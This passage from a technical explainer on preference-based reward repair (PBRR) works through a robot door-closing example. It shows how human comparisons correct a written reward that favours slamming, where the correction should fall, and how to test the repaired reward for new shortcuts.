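A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the realistic ones. With a random written reward, however, PBRR never came close to the best policy on the tomato task. The method therefore depends much more on a sensible written reward than on a competent reference policy. Performance held up under a slight increase in label noise but fell when the noise doubled. At that level, people judge a pair correctly 75% of the time if they would otherwise have judged it correctly 90% of the time.

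A program supplied all the labels from the true reward. At nine seconds a pair, a person would need almost an hour to label 361 pairs and more than 15 hours to label 6,241, and whole episodes take longer to watch than short clips. But the 361 pairs involve only 38 episodes, so a person could watch each episode once and rank them all from best to worst. If the judgements are consistent, this gives the same labels for much less work.

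### One round of repair on Door Close

Suppose the designer trains a policy on the written reward and finds that it slams the door. The reference policy imitates a few demonstrations and closes the door carefully by the handle. People who compare the two always prefer the careful closing.

Counting in hundreds of points keeps the Bradley-Terry probabilities away from certainty. The slam then leads by 5.6, so the written reward gives it a 99.6% chance of winning each comparison. Suppose fitting stops once the repaired reward gives the grasp a 95% chance. The grasp then has to lead by log 19, or 2.94, so the gap must move by 8.54, which is 854 points. PBRR takes nearly all of this from the slam:

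| Behaviour | Written reward | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grasp | 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| Gentle push | 4,615 | 4,615 | 4,006 |
| Slam | 4,860 | 4,006 | 4,006 |
| Arm misses the door | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

After the first round, the gentle push replaces the slam as the behavior with the highest reward, so the next policy pushes instead of grasping. If the designer prefers the grasp, a second round lowers the push's reward by 609 points, which leaves the grasp with the highest reward. If the designer prefers the push, people choose it in the second round, and the robot keeps pushing because the written reward already ranks the push highest.

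The Bradley-Terry loss alone might have split the 854 points evenly, leaving the slam at 4,433 and the grasp at 4,727. The robot would then have started grasping one round sooner, but it would never have tried the push, even if the designer had preferred it.

PBRR can also fail to find the best behaviour. Suppose the designer would most like the robot to close very softly by the handle, which takes 150 steps and earns 3,950. After the second round, the robot grasps the handle at the usual speed and earns 4,300, and people see nothing worse in this than in the reference. The correction therefore stops changing, and the robot never tries the softer closing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example with the same structure.

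#### Where the correction falls

The correction can take the 854 points off different steps of the slam, but some choices would ruin the reward. Suppose it lowers the reward for every step with the door shut. The slam has 480 such steps and the careful closing has 400, so taking one point off each step changes the gap by only 80. Changing it by 854 requires taking 10.7 points off each step, so each step with the door shut would earn −0.7 instead of 10. The repaired reward would rank the careful closing above the slam, as people did, but the robot would earn more by leaving the door open.

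PBRR's third term discourages this, because the careful closing would receive a correction of about −4,270 points when the term favors one near zero. Subtracting about 85 points from each of the ten steps in which the slammed door swings gives a lower loss. The reward can distinguish those steps because its inputs include the door's position at successive steps, which determines the door's speed. A correction that received only the door's current position could not distinguish them.

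The reference policy can also interfere with the correction. If it sometimes misses the door, people prefer the slam to the miss, and the written reward also ranks the slam higher. The second term then pulls the slam's correction back towards zero. This pull weakens as comparisons accumulate, but the designer could avoid most of it by leaving failed reference episodes out of the first round.

### Judging the repair and finding new shortcuts

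To judge the repair, the designer should count slams, pushes and handle closings separately in a new set of attempts. If there are no slams in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a slam.

The repaired reward should also pass the fresh-policy test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks, and all three rewards again produced nearly the best possible behaviour. Training for longer than during the repair did not reduce performance on the traffic and lockdown tasks. On the insulin task, performance eventually declined, so they suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair. A designer who expects to train for longer should run the test for that longer period, with people available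 to compare the behaviours that appear.

New shortcuts are most likely to appear just outside the behaviour that the correction covers. If the correction penalises a fast-swinging door, the robot may learn to swing the door as fast as it can with almost no penalty, since every step saved still earns 7 points. A good way to catch such cases is to have someone watch the highest-scoring episodes, preferably someone who doesn't know which shortcut the designer has just fixed and so won't look only for slams.

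The old comparisons should stay in the data after the door slamming stops. PBRR refits its correction to every comparison collected so far, so slamming keeps its low score while people deal with the next problem. If the designer dropped those comparisons, nothing would keep the correction in place, and slamming would again earn more than any other way of closing the door.
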